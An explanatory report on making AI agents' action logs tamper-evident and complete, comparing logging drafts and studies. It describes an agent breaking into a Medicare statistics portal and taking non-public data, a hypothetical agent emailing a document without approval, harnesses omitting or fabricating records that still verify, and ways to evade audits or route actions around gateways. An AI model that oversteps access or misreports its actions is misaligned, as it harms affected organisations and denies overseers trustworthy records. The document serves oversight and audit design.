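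SCITT requires that everyone with access see the same log, but it leaves the method of ensuring this, such as using witnesses, to whoever runs the service. The order of entries may differ from the order in which the firm signed them. If someone steals the service's signing key, the service may roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. This is a sensible way to recover, but an outsider would have to judge whether the theft was real or an excuse to remove entries. Registering the same statement with two independent services, which SCITT allows, reduces this risk.

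### Three proposals for agents

Neither RFC specifies a format for logs of agent actions. Several people have proposed formats as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. None of the three drafts in the table is an adopted standard.

| Draft | Who signs the entries | Who runs the log | What it records | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGTP-LOG, May 2026 | The platform that issues the agent's identity | The same platform | Creation, suspension and retirement of agents | Merkle tree |
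| SCITT profile for agent execution, April 2026 | The agent's operator | An independent custodian | Each consequential action | Hash chain |
| AIVS, March 2026 | The agent's side, if anyone | Nobody; the record is a file | Each action in a session | Hash chain |

The most important difference for an outsider is who runs the log. In *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), the "governance platform" runs it, and also creates and retires agents' identities. Hood argues that an agent can't forge or omit entries about itself because it doesn't have the platform's key. This is good protection against a misbehaving agent, but a firm that runs its own platform both signs the entries and runs the log. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could sign false entries or present a split view, and proposes witnesses as a defence, but leaves the rules for them to a future version.

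AGTP-LOG wouldn't help much with the email in any case. It requires entries only for lifecycle events, such as an agent's creation or suspension, and not for what the agent does. The log could show that the firm's mail agent was active on 6 March, but probably not that it sent anything.

The draft also has a circular step. An agent's identifier is the hash of its founding document, and the log must reject the document if its hash doesn't match the identifier. The finished document must also contain the log's receipt, which the log issues only after accepting the document. Adding the receipt changes the hash, so the identifier in the log can't match the finished document. Hood could fix this by leaving the receipt out of the hash, but two careful programmers following the current draft may build systems that reject each other's agents.

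In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the firm signs a record of each action and sends it to an evidence custodian, which runs the log. The custodian must be independent of the firm and have no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. Emirdag writes that if one entity both signs the records and runs the log, "the tamper-evidence guarantees are void". This is the right arrangement for a sceptical outsider, although a custodian that depends on the firm's fees may not be fully independent.

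The profile requires a record for any action that commits something to an outside system and can't easily be undone. An external email almost certainly qualifies. The custodian must reject a record if the firm captured it more than 300 seconds before submitting it. The firm could still write a record of the 6 March email on 7 March, but the firm would have to show a capture time from that day or give a false time for the action.

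Emirdag uses a separate hash chain for each agent, and each link includes the agent's identifier and the time of the action. The chained hash in a receipt fixes a record's place after the earlier ones, but a reader who wants to connect it to the current end of the chain has to go through all the records in between. The draft therefore overstates the hash when it says that it gives the same structural guarantee as an inclusion proof in a Merkle tree. The chain also has no witnesses, and Emirdag accepts that a firm and a custodian who collude can fabricate or suppress records without a reader noticing.

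*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) uses no log operator. The agent's side packs a session's hash chain into one file with a public key, a program for checking the chain and, optionally, a signature. The file is easy to email or store, and the reader doesn't have to contact a server. But nobody outside the firm holds an earlier hash, so the firm can edit the session, recompute the chain and sign it again before handing over the file. The checking program also comes from the firm, so a careful reader should use their own copy.

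A more surprising weakness is that AIVS leaves the inputs and outputs out of the formula for each row's hash. The formula uses the row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. An email's recipient address would be an input, so the firm could change press@example.net to an address inside the company, and both the chain and the signature would still be valid. Stone's claim that a change to any field is detectable holds only for the fields in the formula. Adding a hash of the inputs and outputs to the formula would easily fix this.

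### What protection costs

The extra computing is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured it in the Agent Flight Recorder, their prototype for recording agents' actions. The prototype combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree for every 100 entries. It links each tree's root to the previous one and puts the result on a public blockchain. The blockchain replaces witnesses by giving everyone the same 32-byte commitment to check against.

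| | Plain log, no protection | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per entry | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Storage per entry | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Time for the slowest 1% of entries | At least 31 microseconds | At least 30 milliseconds |

The protection therefore adds about 27 microseconds to a typical entry. The paper's summary lists the added time as about 48 microseconds, but that figure is the total. The slowest entries complete a batch of 100, when the recorder builds the tree and signs the blockchain transaction. The 30 milliseconds don't include sending the transaction over the network, which the recorder could do in the background. Even so, the delay is small compared with the time most network actions take.

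These measurements come from artificial workloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs of a coding agent (38 events in total) and found an increase of about 14 microseconds per event. That is a small sample from one kind of agent, but there is little reason to expect a very different result for emails.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the blockchain fees for 100,000 entries at $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, though these fees depend on prices that change a lot. With a blockchain, two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whose log to trust. But they need to know which blockchain account belongs to the firm, and somebody has to keep the entries, because the blockchain has only hashes. The researchers concede that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already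 agreed on an auditor.

With the full system, the verifier detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in the tests, with no false alarms. This is roughly the result expected from the mathematics, so it mainly shows that the program works as designed.

The system doesn't protect entries written after an intruder takes over the machine. Suppose the agent writes one entry a second, the recorder publishes a root at 10:00:00, and an intruder takes full control at 10:00:50. Any change to the entries up to 10:00:00 is detectable. The intruder may be able to rewrite the 50 entries since then, unless a copy exists elsewhere. From 10:00:50 on, the intruder can write whatever they like, and the recorder will hash and publish it like any other entry. Publishing more often shortens the exposed period before the break-in but doesn't protect entries written after it.

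If a recipient distrusts the firm itself, this limit applies from the first entry, because the firm has always fully controlled the machine.

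## What the record contains and who may read it

The entry about the 6 March email may be useless even if nobody tampers with it. If the harness wrote only "send_email, 14:02:11", the entry can have a valid inclusion proof, but readers can't tell from it who received the email or what it contained.

### One entry for one email

A good entry lets an outsider reconstruct what the action did and connect it to the permission and the promise that applied at the time. With invented times, numbers and hashes, the entry for the email could look like this:

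| Field | Content | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `spiffe://firm.example/agents/mailer` | Shows which of the firm's agents acted |
| Time | 6 March 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | Allows comparison with other logs |
| Action | Send email | Shows which rules apply |
| Recipient | press@example.net | Shows that the email was external |
| Attachment | SHA-256 hash, 9c41… | Allows comparison with the file that arrived |
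| Grant | No. 5817 on the authorization server | Leads to the record of who approved what |
| Policy | Agent conduct policy, version 3, hash 52ae… | Fixes the wording of the promise |
| Result | Mail gateway accepted the message at 14:02:12 | Separates a sent email from a blocked or failed attempt |

The recipient and the attachment are the action's arguments, meaning the details that determine its effect. A payment's arguments would include the payee and the amount.

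Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that appears nowhere in the relevant records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. Without the recipient's address, for example, a reader can't distinguish external emails from internal ones, and so can't check the firm's promise for any email.

If the agent sent the email without a grant, the harness should write "none" in that field. An empty field could mean either that there was no grant or that the harness failed to record one.

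A firm that registers the entry just before sending the email, so that it can attach a receipt, doesn't yet know whether the gateway will accept the message. It has to record the result afterwards in a second entry and link the two entries with a shared number.

### What existing formats leave out

Four published formats cover different parts of this list.

| Field | AIMS minimum | Conversation records draft | Agent Alignment Protocol example | Evidence Envelope |
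|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Required | Model and signer, but no field for the agent's identifier | Through the alignment card | Required |
| Time | Required | Optional for each entry | Present | Required |
| Action | Required | Required | Present | Required |
| Arguments | Not required | Required | Absent | Hash only |
| Grant | The decision, and the user if there is one | No field | Absent | Optional details of the token |
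| Policy version | Not required | No field | Card identifier only | References, with no separate version field |
| Result | Not required | In a separate entry | Absent | Required |

AIMS, the identity framework from Kasselman and colleagues, requires tamper-evident logs of authorization decisions. A log that met only the minimum requirements could show that the firm's mail agent asked to send an email on Alvarez's behalf and that the server allowed it, but not where the email went. It would also include a transaction identifier, which an auditor could use to find the matching entry in the gateway's log. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log an identifier or hash of an access token instead of the token itself, because anyone who reads a full token in a log might be able to use it.

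*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a much fuller record. It covers a whole session and has five types of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. A tool call must include the tool's name and input, so the record would contain the address press@example.net. The time and the number that links a call to its result are optional. Anyone can add fields to the format, so the firm could include the grant and the policy version, but other people's checking software couldn't interpret them. The draft seems to be designed mainly for programming agents, because it has detailed fields for the files and lines of code that an agent changed. Its February 2026 version expired in August. The IETF has published a second version, but the proposal is still an individual draft.

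The Agent Alignment Protocol's trace format is meant to explain an agent's decisions. In Mnemom's example, a shopping agent compares options A and B, scores them 0.85 and 0.72, and selects A because B is sponsored. The trace also records that the agent considered referring the choice to a person and why it didn't. It doesn't identify product A, so a customer who got a bad recommendation couldn't match that recommendation to the trace. Mnemom warns that traces are a sample and don't capture every computation.

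*Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026) comes closest to covering the full list. But its format holds hashes of a tool's input and output, so a reader has to get the originals elsewhere. VERIDIC, the company that publishes the specification, has a commercial interest in the format because its own infrastructure for storing such records is proprietary.

### Every action logged, few recoverable

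Nian and colleagues define two measures that separate missing entries from thin ones. The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions about which the log holds at least one field. Record fidelity (RF) applies only to those actions, and averages how many of the necessary fields the log holds for each:

```
ACR = actions with any recorded field / all relevant actions
RF  = average of (necessary fields recorded / necessary fields)
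```

Suppose the firm's agent sends ten emails, and a reader needs four fields to reconstruct each one: the time, the recipient, the hash of the attachment and the result. The log has an entry for every email, so the ACR is 10/10 = 1. But eight of the entries contain only the time, one of the four fields, while the other two are complete. The RF is therefore (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.4, and a reader can reconstruct only two of the emails.

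Either measure can mislead on its own. If the firm deleted the eight thin entries, RF would rise to 1, because the average would cover only the two complete ones, while ACR would fall to 0.2. In this example, the deletion would lower the product of the two measures from 0.4 to 0.2. RF also gives every field the same weight, so a log that held everything except the recipients would score 0.75 and still be useless for checking a promise about external emails.

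Nian and colleagues give no figures on either measure for existing systems, and their evidence about practice is indirect. They ran their own scanner on six well-known open-source agent projects and report 617 security findings, 269 of which they class as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. They argue that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project can have insecure tools and detailed logs, or the reverse.

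The count may also be too high. Nian and colleagues scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, which marked 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad permissions.

Their more encouraging evidence comes from Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers that intercepts tool calls before they run. It records each call's tool, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. The median delay over 1,000 calls, including the time spent checking each call, was 8.3 milliseconds, so writing detailed entries takes little computing time.

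### Logs full of other people's data

Another drawback of detailed entries is that they fill the log with addresses, documents and passwords. *Soei* (2026) describes a search of the raw logs from 45 sessions with software-writing agents. It found strings that looked like passwords or keys in 1,326 records, spread over 16 sessions. People had typed only 44 of these records as prompts. The rest were the agents' own messages (654) and arguments of tool calls (628), because the agents repeated secrets and passed them into commands. Many of the strings may have been harmless, since only 208 were high-confidence matches. Those matches came from five distinct keys, which anyone given the complete logs would have received.

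Protecting the record against tampering makes this worse. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that such a system concentrates the most heavily regulated data in the part that is hardest to change. Encryption is only a partial fix, because the firm under audit usually holds the key and can still read everything.

Logging a hash of the address instead also fails. The hash can't be reversed, but there are so few plausible addresses that an outsider can guess them and check each one. A rival who wants to know whether the firm wrote to the press can hash press@example.net and look for the result in the log. Someone with no particular suspicion can try a whole list. At a million addresses per second, a list of a billion takes about 17 minutes.

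A salt prevents this. It is a random value, different for every entry, that the firm hashes together with the address:

```
commitment = SHA-256(salt || address)
```

The log holds only the commitment. A salt of 32 bytes has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so someone who guesses the right address still can't confirm it without the salt. To reveal the address, the firm gives a reader the address and the salt, and the reader computes the hash and compares it with the log. The firm can't pass off another address, because the hash wouldn't match.

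*PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, uses a similar construction with a fresh 32-byte salt for each decision. One commitment covers all the arguments of a tool call, so the sender can reveal one call and keep the others hidden. But the sender can't reveal an email's recipient without also revealing the call's other arguments. The firm would do better to commit to each field separately. If the agent emailed two people, each could then check their own address without learning the other's.

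Emirdag's Evidence Envelope protects redacted values less well. When an operator redacts a field, the format keeps a plain SHA-256 hash of the original value, and the specification mentions no salt. The format requires at least one such redaction in records of payments and credit decisions. If a redacted field can only be "approved" or "declined", a reader can recover it by hashing both words and comparing the results with the stored hash.

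Hashes of attachments need salts as well. Without a salt, someone who already has a copy of a report can confirm that the firm sent it, even if the report is too long and unfamiliar for anyone to guess. A standard form in which only the name changes is as easy to guess as an address.

### Deleting content and keeping the proof

Data protection laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, give people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. But if the firm stored press@example.net directly in a log entry and later deleted the address, the entry's inclusion proof would fail.

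The usual answer is to keep the content outside the log:

1. The harness draws a fresh salt for each sensitive field and puts only the commitments in the entry.
2. It saves the original values and the salts in an ordinary database, which the firm can edit.
3. The log hashes the entry, with its commitments, into the tree.
4. To disclose the recipient, the firm takes the address and its salt from the database. The reader checks them against the commitment, and then checks the entry's inclusion proof.
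5. To erase the recipient, the firm deletes the address and the salt, including any backups. The entry stays the same, so its proof remains valid.

It is essential to delete the salt as well as the address. Anyone who still had the salt could go back to guessing.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar system for authorizing agents' actions. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content from old rows but keeps the rows themselves. Each row's hash covers only digests of the content and the decisions. The system also adds a record of the redaction to the chain, so later readers can see when the firm removed something. If the digests are unsalted, readers may still be able to guess what the firm erased.

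Other signed records are harder to redact. In the conversation records draft, one signature covers the whole record, so removing an entry invalidates the signature. An IETF draft proposes putting such records inside a vCon, a general container format for conversations, and using vCon's redaction procedures. A presentation at an IETF meeting gives the example of removing one reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the trace. If someone has to sign the shortened version again, readers have to trust that signer that only this entry is missing.

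A firm can also use erasure to hide evidence. Suppose it deletes the address and salt on 8 March, after the complaint. The log still proves that an email was sent, but an auditor can't tell whether the address was external. One remedy is for the email itself to include the log entry, its receipt, and the salts for the recipient's address and the attachment. The recipient already knows both values, so this reveals nothing new, and the firm can't prevent the recipient from opening those fields.

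Birkholz, Heldt and Steele recommend keeping conversation records for at least 12 months to meet the most common requirements. They acknowledge that long retention conflicts with the principle of holding as little personal data as possible, and suggest automatically deleting personal data when the required period ends while keeping the commitments.

It is less clear whether this satisfies every erasure duty. The entry still shows that a certain agent emailed someone at 14:02:11. If the firm forgot to clear the gateway's log, that log shows who received the email. Nian and colleagues also leave open which privacy techniques can preserve enough detail for a proper audit.

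### Four levels of access

With separate commitments, the firm can give different readers different parts of the same log. A reasonable division would be:

| Reader | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Tree heads with witnesses' signatures, and the policy text | That the log has only grown, and which policy the firm published |
| The affected recipient | The entry about their email, its receipt, and the salts for their address and the attachment | That the firm recorded this email and attachment, and which policy and grant it cited |
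| An appointed auditor | All entries for an agreed period with the necessary fields opened, plus the grant and delivery logs | Whether the logs agree, and whether each recorded email has a suitable grant |
| A regulator | What the auditor receives, plus whatever the law allows it to demand from the firm or its suppliers | The same, without relying on an auditor whom the firm chose |

Firms are most likely to overlook the recipient's level of access. It takes little effort to provide, and it would let the person at the press mailbox do more than complain. But they can't tell from grant number 5817 alone whether Alvarez approved this email or a batch of fifty. For that they also need the grant record, which the firm could disclose with unrelated details hidden.

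The method for checking entries can be public even when access to the entries is restricted. Emirdag uses permissions to control who can read the records, and a public method to verify them. An auditor's client can then repeat the check on any entry they are allowed to see.

A restricted record still reveals some information. In the conversation records draft, the session's identifier, the agent's vendor and the starting time stay readable when the rest of the signed record is encrypted. Two recipients of the same record can also recognise it by its signature.

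Birkholz, Heldt and Steele want operators to log authorities' access too, including who read which records, when and on what legal basis. They point out that this log may itself contain personal data.

### The agent's stated reasons

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and some guidance recommends that operators keep it. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele cite advice from the payment card industry's standards body that, where possible, logs should let an auditor examine the prompts and reasoning behind an AI system's output. Their own format has a separate entry type for reasoning, partly so that people can find cases where an agent's actions don't match its reasoning.

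A stated reason is much weaker evidence than a recorded action. If the log shows an email to press@example.net, an auditor can confirm it from the gateway's records and the recipient's mailbox. There is no such outside record of the agent thinking "Alvarez has approved this, so I may send it". Birkholz, Heldt and Steele warn that the visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced the action. An auditor should therefore check the claim about Alvarez against the grant log, and give it almost no weight if the grant is missing.

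Reasoning is more useful when it counts against the agent or the firm. A line such as "there is no approval, but the deadline is close" would be a good reason to investigate, although an auditor would still have to check the grant log to confirm that approval was missing. The reasoning may also point to a cause. If the agent wrote that a document told it to contact the press, an auditor can open that document and look for a planted instruction. An auditor who uses another language model to read the logs needs to be careful, because the same instruction may work on that model too.

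Some model vendors encrypt an agent's reasoning, so the firm can store it but needs the vendor's help to read it. Reasoning can also contain guesses about things a person never disclosed, such as their health or politics, which makes it riskier to keep than the address on an email. Emirdag's format stores only a hash of the reasoning, so an auditor can read the text only if the firm produces it.

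## Why a log that verifies may still be incomplete or false

The firm's harness writes every field of the 6 March entry, including the ones that could show a breach. The append-only log's hash chains and witnesses protect the entry's integrity, which means nobody can alter it undetected once it is logged. But the harness could have written a wrong address or left out the entry. Completeness, which means the log has an entry for every action in scope, is harder to prove than integrity because a missing entry has no hash or signature to check.

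### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that careful reading can't make up for this. Suppose the firm promises that every external email has a grant from the authorization server, and the agent log for March lists two emails, *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant.

1. In one possible history, the agent sent *a* and *b* and nothing else. The firm kept its promise.
2. In another, the agent also sent *c* without a grant, and the harness wrote no entry for it. The firm broke its promise.
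3. The log is identical in both histories, and so are its hashes, its signatures and any tree heads that witnesses countersigned.
4. An auditor who reads only this log has the same evidence either way, so any fixed rule for judging it gives the same verdict.
5. "Kept" would be wrong in the second history and "broken" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule, meaning one that never gives a wrong verdict, has to answer that the log doesn't settle the question.

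Adding records helps only if *c* would have changed one of them. The grant log wouldn't help here, since it has no grant for *c* in either history. The mail gateway's log would help, because it lists two deliveries in the first history and three in the second.

The proof uses a simplified model in which the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. The model also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway, are outside that party's control and accurately record whatever passes through them. If such a writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the model assumes the account's holder gave it.

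These assumptions favor the firm, and dropping them would not make the log more reliable. If the harness can also invent entries, even more histories fit the same log. The assumption about independent writers matters more in practice, because if a recipient distrusts the whole firm, the argument also applies to the gateway's log and the grant log.

Zhao's standard is also strict, because a sound rule must never be wrong. Most auditors accept a small risk of error, and they could still rely on the log if they had good reason, from a source other than the log, to think that omissions are rare.

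### Records that were wrong from the start

*HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reader can learn from the records that harnesses write. The study ran five harnesses, with models from three vendors, on 14 small programming tasks, for a total of 364 runs of at most seven minutes each. Each run took place inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that kept its own record of the run.

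In a separate test, a harness called aider was made to write a false record and hash-chain it. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had hashed whatever it wrote. This follows from how hash chains work, but it is a useful demonstration for anyone who has been told that a chained log is an audit trail.

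SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records even though the researchers ran it exactly as released. It accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the record lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this reason or because the harness had rejected one of a call's arguments.

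These gaps were probably an accident of design, and they hide what the model tried to do more than what it did, since the harness had refused the calls. That is still serious if the firm promised to investigate every attempt to email a blocked address, because such a log could omit those attempts. Among 365 records that the researchers hadn't altered, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader couldn't tell from a record whether it was one of the 33.

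Dai and colleagues also searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that outsiders could check without trusting the software that runs the agent. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing similar. The other three kept an append-only log, one with a checksum, but the software that runs the agent also writes the log.

A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each. A model from another vendor gave the same judgement on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that qualified. Human checks of other properties in the same audit found agreement on 26 of 33 judgements (79%). The researchers had required 80%, so they base no claims on those properties. No human checked the judgements on the property they do report, so the count of sixteen is somewhat less certain than it looks.

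### Careful readers miss the changes

To test whether an auditor could notice an altered record, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy. They removed something, rewrote something (such as turning a failed test into a passed one) or added something that never happened. Three language models and a panel of 20 people then judged, one record at a time, whether someone had altered it. Three people read each copy, and the majority's judgment counted.

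| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most changes, but largely because it flagged so many records, altered or not. Even Claude's rates would be hard to work with. If 20 of an auditor's 1,000 records were altered, Claude would flag about 10 of them, along with 49 unaltered ones.

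The researchers refined their method until the changes were so subtle that a strong model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could tell which was which no better than chance. A clumsy forger would presumably be easier to catch, but a firm that controls the harness has every opportunity to be careful.

Omissions were the hardest to notice. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged all 14 invented sentences. These were much easier to notice because an invented sentence can contradict the rest of the record, which a well-chosen omission does not do.

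Given the record, the same three models correctly named the programming fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when given only the finished code. But when asked which of the passages they quoted rested on more than the agent's own words, each model overestimated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. An audit report that quotes the log at length may therefore have much weaker support than its author believes.

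### A ledger outside the harness

A second writer is a party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. Zhao recommends that operators name one for every class of consequential action and regularly compare its record with the agent's. In the sandbox built by Dai and colleagues, the second writer worked like this:

1. Every request from the harness to the model, and every reply, passed through a separate program that copied it into a ledger.
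2. Another program logged each process that the agent started and each file that changed.
3. Each row in the ledger contained the hash of the row before, and a public service timestamped the latest row.
4. After the run, a script split the harness's record into small units and compared them with the ledger in both directions. Anything in the ledger but not in the record was an omission. Anything in the record but not in the ledger was an invention or a rewrite.

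The comparison doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about what looks suspicious. On the 28 runs where aider wrote falsely, it reported all 28 falsehoods.

The test on 84 runs with GPT-5.5 is the most convincing because the researchers fixed every rule before the records existed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of those 84, but these were real gaps in SWE-agent's records. When the researchers later added two more harnesses under the same rules, the comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms on the 56 unaltered records.

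The comparison did less well in an earlier test, where it reported 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which isn't sent back to the model and so doesn't appear in the ledger of model traffic. Widening the list of exceptions cut the false alarms to one, but the researchers did this after seeing the records.

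The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to write fabricated passages that would pass the check. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the script checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. They then changed one line so that each ledger row could support only one passage, and the model failed in all 50 attempts of the next round. An auditor should expect more loopholes like this in any new comparison script.

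A harness could also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test output to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the ledger's model traffic also contained the false result. The process log still had the test program's real exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. That code revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. For an email agent, the gateway's delivery log would provide a similar check.

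The study has several limits for someone like the email's recipient. It covers five harnesses, short programming tasks and one operator. The agents didn't need to contact anyone, so in the 84 runs with GPT-5.5 the researchers could block every network connection except the one through the logging program. An email agent needs at least one more outgoing connection to send its messages.

The researchers also assume that whoever runs the sandbox is honest. A dishonest firm could rewrite the ledger as easily as the agent log, unless someone else holds a copy. For the same 84 runs, the researchers retrieved the model vendor's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. This is a strong check on the firm if the vendor keeps copies and is willing to release them.

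### Gateways and the routes around them

The firm in the email case already has something like a second log writer, because every external email is supposed to pass through the mail gateway. In one variant of Zhao's case, the agent log lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four. The agent log is signed and chained, and it verifies. An auditor who read only that log would have no reason to ask about the fourth email.

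The gateway's log still doesn't show who sent it. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm could settle this by having the gateway record each connecting program, which is easy if the agent has its own credential.

Checking the agent log's entries against deliveries is just as useful. An entry with no matching delivery could mean that the gateway blocked the email, the harness recorded an email it never sent, or the email left by another route.

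A gateway records only what passes through it. If the agent had uploaded the document through the form on example.net, sent it from a private webmail account, or shared it by changing its permissions in a cloud folder, the mail gateway would have no record of it. A firm can close many of these routes by blocking all other connections from the agent's machine, as in the sandbox, but somebody still has to log the agent's use of each other service it legitimately needs. An outsider should therefore ask the firm how it stops the agent from bypassing the gateway, and who checks that this still works.

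### Gaps in the numbering

Numbered entries make some omissions visible. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders at five points that an agent can hardly avoid: calling a model, calling a tool, messaging another agent, writing to its memory and delegating a task. The paper calls these recorders witnesses, but they do a different job from the witnesses that countersign tree heads. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel, signs them with a key in a trusted execution environment, and continuously publishes a summary to a transparency log.

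Suppose the recorder for tool calls has written entries 211 to 214, and 213 is the email to press@example.net. If the firm deletes entry 213, anyone who reads the rest will notice the jump from 212 to 214. The firm can't renumber the later entries without the recorder's key. The recorder can also raise an alarm as soon as an entry arrives with the wrong number, without waiting for an audit.

If the firm suppresses entry 214, the newest in the log, no gap appears in the numbering unless another entry follows. A recorder could fix this by publishing its latest number every hour, even when there are no new entries.

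The numbers help only if the recorder assigns them as the action passes. In Emirdag's log profile, a record fails verification unless its number is exactly one higher than the last. But the profile allows the firm's own software to assign the numbers. If that software drops the email before numbering it, the next action gets the next number and the sequence has no gap. Letting the independent custodian assign the numbers doesn't solve this, because the custodian can't number a record that the firm never submits. Emirdag writes that a gap is evidence of suppression even when the software that captures the actions is compromised, but a competent attacker would remove the record before it is numbered, which leaves no gap.

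Sardianos and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the channels that have a recorder. They propose that operators publish a signed profile before the system starts, listing the channels they record and the ones they know they don't. This is a good idea even for a firm that adopts nothing else from the design. Investigators could then tell whether a record has gone missing or was never made, and customers could see beforehand which questions the firm won't be able to answer.

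HANSARD's designers also accept that a dishonest recorder can't be defeated inside a single organisation. At best, its records will conflict with those of other organisations, so an investigation may name a responsible party only when independent recorders in separate organisations agree. HANSARD is a design on paper, and nobody has measured the overhead of running five recorders in a busy system, which the designers list as an open problem.

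### What the recipients can catch together

The person at the press mailbox has the email itself, which the firm can't edit. They can ask the firm for the email's log entry and its inclusion proof. If the firm can't produce the entry, it is missing from the log, and the DKIM signature still ties the email to the firm's domain. Accountants do a similar check when they ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe and then look for those amounts in the company's books.

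The log also needs a deadline for entries, say five minutes after the action. Otherwise the firm could leave out every email and add an entry only when somebody asks about one. A timestamped receipt from the log's operator would show whether an entry was late.

Few recipients will ever do this, but a firm that omits many emails needs all of them to stay unchecked. Let *p* be the probability that a recipient checks a given omitted email and finds the entry missing. The email escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the checks are independent of each other, all *m* omitted emails escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the chance that at least one recipient catches the firm is

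1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

If one recipient in a hundred checks, *p* is 0.01, which gives:

| Omitted emails (*m*) | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

A firm that routinely leaves emails out of its log would therefore run a high risk of being caught, even if 99% of recipients never check the log. But there is almost no chance of catching a firm that omits one embarrassing email, which may well be the more common temptation.

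Recipients' checks may also not be independent. Suppose all 300 omitted emails went to employees of one company, whose IT department checks either everything or nothing. If there is a 1% chance that it checks, the chance of detection is 1%, not the 95% that independent checks would give. The same problem arises if most recipients use the same mail program, because whether they check may depend on whether it includes a checking tool.

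The firm may also choose which emails to omit. It could log everything sent to banks and journalists, who are more likely to check, and leave out emails to private individuals. If only one in 10,000 of those people checks, a firm that omits 300 emails has about a 3% chance of being caught. Unannounced tests by an outsider, such as a consumer group, would help. The group could correspond with the agent from ordinary-looking addresses and then ask for the log entries.

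Some recipients don't want to report anything. A journalist, for example, may be glad to receive a leaked document. If a recipient does complain, the institution may say that a member of staff sent the email rather than its agent, and the DKIM signature can't disprove this.

Many actions have no recipient. If the agent opens a client's folder that it had promised to leave alone, copies personal data into its own memory, or deletes a file that nobody misses, no outsider gets anything to compare with the log. Only the firm or its suppliers, such as the company that hosts the folder, could keep a second record of these actions.

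### The Medicare portal

An affected organisation may also have a record of an action and not know that there is anything to look for. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It was running on an experimental model without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had given it the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

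| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
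| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal and takes it offline |

Services Australia therefore learned of the action from the operator, 12 weeks after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

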